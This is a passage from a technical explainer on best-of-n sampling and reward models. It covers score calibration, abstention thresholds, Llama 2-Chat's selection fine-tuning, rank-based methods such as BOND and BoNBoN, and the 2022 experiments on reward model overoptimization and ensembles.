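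| Selection alone, best of 8 | 71% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 68% | 87% |
| Reinforcement learning and best of 8 | 78% | 84% |

Reinforcement learning "alone" still involved a choice between two replies, one with evidence and one without. Selection alone barely changed the quality of the replies with evidence, but it led the system to give evidence much more often.

Reinforcement learning added less than the gain from 71% to 78% suggests. DeepMind started that training from a model it had already fine-tuned on replies that annotators liked, and selecting the best of eight replies from that model gave 76%. The remaining 2 points are within the margin of error. Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning both more clearly reduced how often the model broke rules when annotators tried to provoke it, and the full system broke them in 8% of these conversations. Glaese and colleagues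 found that people consistently preferred replies chosen by selection, whichever model wrote them.

### Why a threshold needs calibration

Training on comparisons leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this zero can differ for every prompt. A reward model could score two excellent answers to one question 1 and 2, and two terrible answers to another question 4 and 5, without increasing its training loss. A threshold of 3 would reject both excellent answers and accept both terrible ones.

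Scores for different prompts are somewhat comparable because the same network produces them all, but not reliably so. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, found that the median score varied widely across 100 prompts, and they consider a fixed threshold inadequate. GopherCite's single threshold probably worked because the reward model was also trained on absolute ratings, and because all the prompts were questions to answer from a web page.

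Annotators could compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley–Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that this is theoretically sound and can improve the quality of the annotations. It would put the scores for all prompts on one scale, though its zero would still be arbitrary. Annotators would also have to judge, for example, whether a good recipe is better than a good proof.

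The usual remedy is to have people label a sample of answers as good or bad, and then fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends this calibration wherever a system uses scores as a safety check. The developer can then choose a threshold based on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a good answer earns 1 point, a bad one loses 4 and declining earns 0, answering is better than declining only when the probability of a good answer is above 80%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) traces this rule to work by Chow in 1970. The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) explains that when they are badly calibrated, the system effectively applies a different threshold from the one the developer set.

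Calibration must also account for n. If 1% of the bad answers to a hard question score above the threshold, at least one of 64 bad answers will do so 47% of the time. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), which covers 2,878 combinations of problem and model with 10,000 answers each, reports that correct answers scored higher on average but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. So some of the very highest scores may belong to wrong answers, which would make the problem worse. Developers should therefore calibrate on answers selected from the same number of samples as in actual use.

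### Letting annotators reject every answer

Another solution is to collect absolute judgements along with the comparisons. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose giving annotators an outside option, which means that they can choose one of the answers or reject them all. The reward model treats rejection as one more option, with a score fixed at zero:

$$P(i \text{ is chosen}) = \frac{e^{r(i)}}{1 + e^{r(1)} + \dots + e^{r(k)}}$$

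The 1 in the denominator is e⁰ because the outside option has a score of 0. Annotators would accept an answer with a positive score more often than they would reject it.

For the four answers from earlier sections, with scores of 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.0, the formula predicts that annotators will reject all of them 14% of the time. If every score were 2 points lower, the predicted comparisons between answers would be the same, but annotators would reject all four 56% of the time, so the rejections determine where zero lies on the score scale. Because annotators judge acceptability separately for each prompt, an answer can be good enough for a casual question but not for a medical one.

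Sparrow had used a similar method three years earlier. Its annotators could mark all the replies as bad, and when they did, the loss treated an imaginary reply with a score of 0 as the winner. DeepMind used this to train the preference scorer, while Rho and Lee use it to decide when to answer.

The outside option brings back a problem that comparisons were meant to avoid, since annotators can disagree about what is acceptable just as they disagree about what deserves a 7 out of 10. Rho and Lee couldn't observe such disagreement in their experiment because they used a simulated annotator.

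### Stopping once an answer is good enough

A system can also stop sampling early if its scores have a meaningful zero. Rho and Lee divide a budget of 32 answers into two batches of 16. If the best answer in the first batch scores above a threshold, the system returns it. Otherwise, it generates the second batch and checks the best of all 32. If that answer also falls short, the system can decline or return it anyway.

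Rho and Lee tested a fast version, with a threshold of zero, and a strict version, which raises the threshold as the number of answers grows to offset the greater chance that a bad answer gets a high score by luck. To set the strict thresholds, they collected scores on hard prompts, for which the model rarely produced an acceptable answer. If 97% of single answers to these prompts score below zero, the threshold for 32 answers is the score that the best of 32 falls below 97% of the time. Only about one answer in 1,000 exceeds that score. In the experiment, the thresholds were 0.60 after 16 answers and 0.75 after 32.

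| Outcome | Standard best-of-32 | Strict version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answer, accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 | 1,510 |
| Unacceptable answer, accepted | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Acceptable answer, rejected | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Unacceptable answer, rejected | 177 | 336 | 192 |

The strict version reduced false acceptances from 210 to 63, the 70% fall in reliability failures that Rho and Lee report. But it also rejected 474 more acceptable answers than standard selection, or about three for every false acceptance it avoided. The higher thresholds account for the drop in false acceptances, because the fast version used the same batches but accepted slightly more bad answers than standard selection. The fast version cut the average time per prompt by over 22%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds. The gains in reliability and speed come from different settings, so a user can't have both in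 full.

Both results come from a very narrow test. A language model with only 270 million parameters continued the opening words of film reviews, and an answer was acceptable if a sentiment classifier gave it a probability above 50% of being positive. The same classifier, with random noise added, also took the place of annotators in training the reward model. Sentiment is much easier to judge than whether a long answer is correct, so the results may not apply to a general assistant.

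Standard selection became less reliable as n grew in this test. False acceptances rose from 104 with one answer to 210 with 32, even though the average quality of the answers improved.

Kalayci and colleagues' method stops early without setting a minimum acceptable score. It generates another answer only if the expected improvement in score exceeds a penalty for the extra computation. If the four answers in the example are equally likely and the best so far scores 0.4, another draw has a one-in-four chance of gaining 0.8 points, an average gain of 0.2. The system should therefore continue if the penalty is 0.1 and stop if it is 0.25. In practice, the system has to estimate the range of scores for each prompt as it samples. On two sets of assistant prompts, the method matched the scores of ordinary best-of-n selection with 15–35% fewer answers. It saves computation but can't detect when every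 answer is bad, because it compares answers only with what the model can produce.

### Teaching the language model to decline

Developers can also let the language model decide whether to answer, but results so far favour a separate check. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) declined 47% of questions when its instructions set a confidence threshold of only 10%.

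*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares a trained selector, which chooses among existing answers or declines, with reinforcement learning that teaches the language model to decline. On trivia questions, the selector answered more questions with fewer errors than the alternatives it was tested against, while the results for reinforcement learning were inconclusive. One difficulty is that this kind of training rewards each response relative to the others for the same question. If all the sampled responses attempt an answer, a penalty for answering lowers every reward equally and cancels out, so the model gets no signal that it should have declined. The study used one family of models and short English questions.

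## Training a model on its own selected answers: Llama 2-Chat

A developer can run best-of-n selection during training instead of when a user asks a question. The language model writes several answers to each training prompt, the reward model picks the best, and ordinary supervised learning makes the language model more likely to produce the selected answers. The trained model then generates only one answer to each user's question, which takes no extra computation. Meta used this method, selection fine-tuning, to build Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models with up to 70 billion parameters described in *Llama 2* (2023). Later methods are designed to reproduce best-of-n selection more exactly, using mathematics that also explains how selection differs from reinforcement learning.

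### Fourteen weeks of comparisons

Meta first fine-tuned its models on 27,540 demonstrations, then collected comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model and chose the better one. They also rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (the rating they also used when unsure). Meta asked for pairs rather than longer rankings to cover as many different prompts as possible.

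Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in batches, with 5,561 in the first and 249,356 in the last. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, it kept collecting comparisons of its latest models' answers. As the chat models improved, annotators found it harder to choose and marked a growing share of pairs as negligibly different.

Helpfulness and safety can conflict, so Meta collected separate comparisons for each and trained two reward models. On a scale from 0 to 1, an explanation of how people set up Ponzi schemes scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to explain how to cheat car buyers scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model predicted 63.2% of annotators' choices and the safety model predicted 56.2%. These figures include many pairs of answers that annotators could barely tell apart.

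### Adding a margin to the loss

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss ignores how strongly an annotator preferred the winner. Meta put this information back by subtracting a margin m from the score difference, with a larger m for stronger preferences:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}) - m\big)$$

Suppose the winner leads by 0.8 points. Without a margin, the loss is 0.37. If the annotator called the winner significantly better and m is 1, the loss is 0.80, so training pushes the two scores further apart. Meta tried two sets of margins for the helpfulness model and measured its accuracy on each kind of pair:

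| Margins, from the clearest pairs to the closest | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The average gain was only about half a point. The margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and Meta warns that PPO can be sensitive to such changes. They don't affect best-of-n selection as long as the order of the answers stays the same.

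### Selection first, PPO last

Meta produced five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat and used only selection fine-tuning for the first four. In each round, Meta generated K answers to every prompt with the latest 70-billion-parameter model, selected one with the best reward model available at the time, and fine-tuned on the selected answers. Meta also trained the smaller models on the answers selected from the large model.

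Meta plotted the best and median scores among 1 to 100 answers per prompt. The best score rises with the number of answers while the median stays level, and the gap between them is the potential gain from training on the best answers. The gap also depends on how varied the answers are, which the sampling temperature affects. For a model that had already gone through this training, temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 worked best for sampling 10 to 100 answers. The best temperature changed as the model was trained, so Meta had to keep readjusting it.

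Training on selected answers can also weaken skills. Meta trained the third version only on answers from the second, and it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, Meta added the top answers from all earlier rounds. It reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures.

*Llama 2* distinguishes selection fine-tuning from PPO by breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of answers sampled per prompt, which is many in selection fine-tuning and one in PPO. Depth refers to how often the model is updated between samples. PPO samples from the model produced by the previous update, while selection fine-tuning uses the same model for a whole round. Repeating the selection rounds makes the two methods more alike, because the model is then updated between rounds.

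For the fifth version, Meta ran PPO on a model it had already trained on selected answers. PPO needs a single score, so Meta used the safety score for risky prompts and for any answer whose safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Under this rule, helpfulness can't make up for a very low safety score, whereas in Sparrow a reply's popularity could outweigh a probable rule violation. But in tests, the threshold caught only 55% of unsafe answers, and 11% of the answers it flagged were safe.

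Meta's reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third version. Those reward models may overrate a model trained to score well on them, so Meta also used GPT-4 as a judge, and it preferred the final version more than 60% of the time. Human evaluators favoured Llama 2-Chat by less. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, the largest model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, a win rate of about 52% when a tie counts as half a win. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks. Each version was also trained using newer reward models and more comparisons than the last, so the improvement between versions can't all be due to selection fine-tuning.

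In *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert calls the method "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in its field. One undocumented choice is whether to keep the best answer to each prompt or the highest-scoring answers overall. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four answers each, the five highest scores include two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Choosing overall also means comparing scores across prompts, although Bradley–Terry training does not put those scores on a common scale. As a check, Lambert suggests training a second model on randomly chosen answers from the same samples. If it does equally well, selecting answers with the reward model isn't helping.

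A program can often check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so developers don't need a learned reward model. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this version of the method, which typically fine-tunes the model on only the correct answers.

### The target of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement fine-tuning aims at a different distribution from selection. Written as a sum over answers, with ρ for the base model and π for the model in training, its objective is

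$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

The best trade-off, as in the first four-answer table, is the exponentially tilted distribution, with a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see why, solve this for r(y) and substitute it into the objective, which gives

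$$\beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Training can't change the first term, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) note in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* that this result appeared in earlier work, including the 2019 experiments on fine-tuning GPT-2.

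For the four answers used earlier, the tilted distribution at β = 1 looks similar to best-of-4, but the two respond very differently if the reward model raises the top score from 1.2 to 5:

| Answer | Base model | Tilted, top score 1.2 | Tilted, top score 5 | Best-of-4, either score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.561 | 0.983 | 0.684 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.252 | 0.010 | 0.254 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.005 | 0.059 |
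| Fourth | 0.25 | 0.062 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

Reinforcement learning takes into account how much higher one answer scores than another, whereas selection uses only the order of the scores. In 98% of cases, the tilted distribution returns the answer with the score of 5, which is appropriate if that score reflects a real and strong preference, but not if the reward model overrated the answer.

Ignoring the size of the lead also has a drawback. If the second answer's score were 1.19, almost as high as the first's, the tilted distribution would give the two answers nearly equal probabilities, 0.430 and 0.426, but best-of-4 would still return the first more than twice as often as the second.

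A reward model can therefore suit one method and not the other. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n selection, but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. For example, scores of 0.003, 0.002, 0.001 and 0 rank four answers correctly, which is enough for best-of-4 selection. But at β = 1, the tilted distribution for these scores gives each answer a probability of almost exactly one quarter, so the model would learn almost nothing from them.

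### Selection as reinforcement learning on ranks

Best-of-n selection also has a tilted form, but with ranks in place of scores. Let u again be an answer's position, from 0 to 1, when the base model's answers are lined up by score. When every individual answer is very unlikely, best-of-n selection multiplies an answer's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, which we can rewrite as

$$n\,u^{\,n-1} = n\,e^{(n-1)\ln u}$$

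This is the tilted distribution with score ln u and β = 1/(n−1). Best-of-n selection therefore gives the same distribution as perfect reinforcement learning on the logarithm of an answer's rank. A larger n corresponds to a weaker KL penalty, since β is 1 for best-of-2 and 1/63 for best-of-64.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), who derive this equivalence in *BOND*, point out that the logarithm penalizes bad answers more than it rewards good ones. An answer that moves from the median to the top gains 0.69 points, while one that falls to the bottom 1% loses 3.91. They conjecture that this makes selection harder to exploit than ordinary reinforcement learning.

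The rank view also gives the win rate. Suppose we compare the best of n answers with one new answer from the base model, and the reward model is the judge. All n + 1 answers are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. The new answer has it with probability 1/(n+1). Otherwise the highest-scoring answer is among the original n, and selection returns it. The win rate of best-of-n is therefore

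$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

This gives win rates of 80% for best-of-4 and 98.5% for best-of-64 if ties are rare. In the four-answer example, where the same answer often comes up twice, the best-of-4 win rate is 77.9%.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked whether any other distribution could win more often at the same KL divergence. An answer with rank u beats a share u of the base model's answers, so the win rate is the average of u. Maximizing the win rate for a given divergence is then the usual reinforcement learning problem with u as the score. The solution multiplies each base probability by e^(cu), where the constant c depends on the divergence allowed. Their formulas give these values:

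| n | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n win rate | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Best-of-n selection never falls more than one percentage point short, and the gap soon becomes negligible.

### Links to the original scores

Under stronger assumptions, best-of-n also comes close to the optimum for the original scores. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves this in a simplified setting for very long answers, where n grows exponentially with answer length. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) finds a rough equivalence when the scores follow a mixture of bell curves. The matching β depends on n and on the spread of the prompt's scores, so it varies from prompt to prompt. PPO uses one β for all prompts and changes the model most where scores vary most.

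*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) removes the need for these assumptions by changing the selection rule. The method picks one of the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(score/λ), instead of always returning the top one. Very small values of λ give ordinary best-of-n selection, and very large ones give the base model. For any λ in between, the result approaches the tilted distribution with β = λ as n grows, and the remaining KL divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n. An operator could approximate the goal of reinforcement learning this way without training anything, but the result would again depend on the size of the scores.

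### What the win rate leaves out

The n/(n+1) formula gives the win rate according to the reward model that made the selection. Like the KL formula, it does not depend on how good the reward model is. For n = 64 it gives 98.5%, but WebGPT's annotators preferred the best of 64 answers to a single one only 68% of the time. Annotators are inconsistent, which would lower their rate even with a perfect reward model, but errors in the scores can also lower it. Gui and colleagues assume that the scores are right, and only the proofs of 2025 and 2026 cover scores that are wrong.

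The comparison with reinforcement learning is also between ideal distributions. PPO adjusts a neural network using a limited number of samples, and in practice it doesn't reach its optimum. In OpenAI's summarization project, PPO probably moved about three times as far from the base model as selection did for a similar score.

Win rate may not be the right goal either, because it counts a narrow win the same as a decisive one. Gui and colleagues consider it inappropriate when scores have a meaningful absolute scale.

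### Best-of-n quality from a single answer

Best-of-n selection is close to optimal by this measure but needs n answers for every question, so several teams have tried to train a model whose single answers follow the best-of-n distribution. Meta's method already has this target, because with unlimited data, the distribution that makes the winning answers most probable is the best-of-n distribution. But the model learns slowly from winning answers alone. Gui and colleagues trained a model on the best of eight answers per prompt and saw only a marginal improvement over the base model.

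One probable reason is that best-of-8 is only 1.2 nats from the base model, so a winning answer looks much like any other. The model has to learn a slight preference from the winning answers alone, without seeing the rejected ones. Meta ran several rounds with new reward models, so its success doesn't contradict this result.

Gui and colleagues' own method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of the eight answers. Selection makes the best answer more probable and the worst much less so. On average, the logarithms of these two changes differ by

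$$(n-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

which is 18.15 nats for n = 8. BoNBoN trains the model to reproduce this difference. With that loss alone, a model can cheat by making both answers less probable, provided that the worst one falls further, and the lost probability tends to go to very long answers. BoNBoN therefore also trains on the winners in the ordinary way.

In a dialogue test, single answers from a BoNBoN model beat the base model's about 85% of the time, according to scores from the reward model that had selected the training data. By the n/(n+1) formula, best-of-8 would win 88.9% of the time, and a win rate of 85% corresponds to the best of five or six. Gui and colleagues compared BoNBoN with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and with a variant called IPO. These methods reached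 similar win rates only with larger side effects, in some cases nearly doubling answer length. The estimated KL divergence did not capture this change well, so a low divergence doesn't guarantee that little else has changed.

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) kept PPO but replaced the reward model's score in the objective with a quantity based on an answer's rank among the base model's answers. They estimated the ranks from about 200 answers per prompt, drawn before training. Increasing n then requires no more computation, because n is only a number in the objective.

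They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using one reward model for training and a larger one for grading. Selecting the best of 100 summaries did best at every temperature. The rank-based model clearly beat ordinary PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and did about as well at higher ones. In one example, the base model's summary scored 3.08, PPO's scored 4.59, the rank-based model's scored 6.79, and the best of 100 scored 9.18. On that post, rank-based training achieved about 61% of the gain from selection while generating one summary instead of 100.

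Amini and colleagues also trained models to write positive film reviews and looked for those that no other model beat on both win rate and KL divergence. Their own method produced 50% of these models, DPO 42%, and PPO and BoNBoN 4% each. Gui and colleagues had found their own method, BoNBoN, better than DPO. Each team's method therefore did best in its own tests, and the ranking seems to depend on the task and settings.

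### Reaching a large n in small steps

Imitating best-of-n directly is hard when n is large, because raising u to the power n − 1 magnifies any error in estimating the rank. Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid this by repeatedly training the model to imitate best-of-2. Taking the better of two answers from a model that already imitates best-of-2 is the same as taking the best of four from the original model. Ten rounds of perfect imitation would therefore match best-of-1,024, and twenty would match the best of about a million.

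Their practical version, J-BOND, draws one answer from the model in training and two from a slowly updated copy of it. If the new answer scores below both others, it gets a reward of −ln 16, or about −2.77. Otherwise it gets 0. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is exactly ln 0.5, or about −0.69, as the theory requires. For other answers the rule only approximates the theoretical value, but it needs just three samples per prompt. J-BOND also trains directly on the better of the copy's two answers.

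Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, on Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma. J-BOND reached higher scores for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE at any of four penalty strengths. Google used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1 and several related models. With J-BOND, the developer doesn't have to choose n in advance but does have to decide when to stop training, because the score keeps rising and too large an effective n leads to over-optimization.

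Later work tries to make this kind of training more efficient. In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) treat repeated best-of-n imitation as a game in which a model competes against itself, and report faster training with fewer samples. Jiao and colleagues propose returning to supervised learning, but on all the base model's answers, each weighted by e^(score/β), instead of only the winners. This method targets the tilted distribution for the original scores, so the result again depends on the size of those scores.

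*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses ranks for a different purpose, to calculate the constant Z exactly. With ordinary scores, no one can do this, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. But the ranks of the base model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt. If the rank u is used as the score, Z is therefore always β(e^(1/β) − 1), or 1.72 when β = 1. The tilted formula then gives an exact target for each answer. At β = 1, the top answer should become 1.58 times as probable as before and the worst 0.58 times. Training can fit the model to these targets one answer at a time, without using pairs of answers to cancel Z.

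## What happens as the number of samples grows: the experiments of 2022

Training methods such as J-BOND can imitate selection from thousands of answers, so developers have to decide how large n should be. A larger n can make the average selected answer worse, but only if the reward model is imperfect. A larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that such a model greatly overrates. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

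### Two kinds of error

Whether a larger n does harm depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Suppose the quality of the base model's answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score for each answer equals the answer's quality plus an independent error.

In the first case, the errors also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. This noise is light-tailed, meaning that very large errors almost never occur. Quality accounts for half the variance of the scores, so on average half of the top-scoring answer's lead comes from higher quality. The top-scoring answer out of 100 has an average score of 3.5 and an average quality of 1.8.

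In the second case, the reward model scores 99% of answers exactly right but gives the other 1% at least 10 points too many. Half of these errors exceed 20 points and a tenth exceed 100, so the errors are heavy-tailed. An overrated answer scores higher than every correctly scored one, but its quality is no better than average.

| n | Average quality, light-tailed errors | Average quality, heavy-tailed errors | Chance that the pool contains a large error (second case) |
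|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 10% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.0 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 | over 99.9% |

With light-tailed errors, quality keeps rising as n grows, but more and more slowly. With heavy-tailed errors, quality peaks at about 1.5 when n is a little over 20, then falls back to the level of a single random answer.

As in the earlier example of the flawed summaries, accuracy on random pairs does not reveal this. The second reward model orders 99% of these pairs correctly, compared with only 75% for the first.

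### A large reward model in place of people

To find out how real reward models behave, researchers need to measure true quality at many values of n, which takes more human judgements than most projects can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

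They then optimized the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each small reward model, using PPO and best-of-n selection with n up to 60,000. They treated the judge's score of each answer as its true quality.

One question in the experiment was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter reward model gave its highest score to "A sponge", which is correct. Out of 100, it gave its highest score to a description of a tornado. The reward model's score was 0.23 for the sponge answer and 0.90 for the tornado answer, while the judge's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, but the averages over many questions followed smooth curves.

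### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the judge's score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For small changes to a model, KL grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. Two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

R is the gain in the judge's score over the original model. α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimization reduces it. Each method has its own coefficients α and β.

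The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL of 6.25 nats. By the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, that corresponds to about 1,400 samples:

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
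| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, best-of-64 achieves 92% of the largest possible gain. Reaching the peak takes 22 times as many samples, and even 60,000 samples reduce the gain only slightly from there. The gain doesn't return to zero until d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples. With these coefficients, a developer who chose too large an n would waste a lot of computation but lose little quality.

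The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has a flaw near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

Gao and colleagues prove that if quality and error both follow bell curves, expected quality always rises with the score, as in the first case above, so light-tailed noise can't explain why quality eventually falls in these curves. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after length has stopped helping.

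### Larger reward models and more data

Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimization. For best-of-n selection, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's size, and β fell as size increased. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted reward models of every size, and only β fell. These trends were regular enough to predict the peak score from the reward model's size.

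More comparisons also led to higher true scores and less over-optimization, but α and β didn't follow as simple a trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Four times as much new data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times didn't help. There was weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and the amount of data they were trained on.

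True quality peaked at almost the same KL for the 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter language models. The larger model gained less from optimization because its answers were better to start with.

### How far reinforcement learning moves

As in the summarization project, PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n selection to improve the answers, and it also reached a far higher KL before it made them worse. Each PPO update starts from the result of the last one, and without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates.

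The formulas show the same difference. With invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = 4.5, where the KL is 20 nats. Doubling the KL from there loses about 8% of the gain, whereas doubling it from the peak of the best-of-n example loses 17%.

KL is a poor way to compare PPO with selection, because it also counts changes that affect neither the small reward model's score nor true quality. The two methods looked more alike when compared by the small reward model's score. For a given score, PPO at first produced lower true quality than selection, but its true quality peaked higher.

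The KL penalty, which is meant to protect against over-optimization, did little in this experiment. At a given KL, it raised the score from the small reward model but did not change the judge's score, so it worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they switched the penalty off in their other experiments.

They also used the formula to estimate how much it helps to retrain the reward model along the way. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each and the same α and β throughout, the final score is β·d·ln k higher than with a single stage. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four. This fits the simulations by Wolf and colleagues, in which most methods gained little after the third round.

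### A judge that was also a model

The experiment's main weakness is that no person judged the optimized answers. For the riddle, the best of 30,000 answers was about a pothole that lets water in and damages vehicles. The judge scored it 0.55, higher than the correct answer's 0.48.

Such errors could make over-optimization look milder than it is. The small reward models had the same architecture as the judge and were trained on its labels. Answers that benefited from a mistake they shared would count as improvements, and would be selected more often as n grew. The judge's labels were also consistent, while human annotators often contradict themselves. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up leaves out the gap between what labels reward and what people want.

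The general shape of the curves has more support than the exact position of the peak. Gao and colleagues saw visually similar results with WebGPT. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4 as the judge. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But their formula for best-of-n, a quadratic curve in d, fitted about equally well.

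### Combining several reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and trust a high score only when they agree. Such a group is called an ensemble. There are several ways to combine the scores, and they can lead to different choices. Suppose five reward models score three answers:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
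|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 0.2, 0.1, 6.0, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.1 | −1.25 |
| Bad, overrated by all | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

Given only the first two answers, the mean picks the bad one because of a single large error, while the other two rules pick the sound one. All three rules fail on the third answer.

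*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested these rules in a set-up like OpenAI's. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. Each ensemble had five small reward models trained on the same comparisons, differing only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

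With up to 12,500 samples, the lowest-score rule and the variance rule showed no over-optimization, even with flipped labels. The mean did over-optimize when labels were flipped. At the largest n, ensembles scored up to about 30% higher than single reward models when labels were clean and 75% higher when they were flipped. Some of that advantage exists because single reward models can be well past their peak at that n, so a developer who chose n carefully would gain less from using an ensemble.

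Over-optimization was still harder to prevent with PPO. The lowest-score and variance rules reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers. The KL penalty was therefore more useful than in OpenAI's experiment, but mainly when combined with an ensemble.

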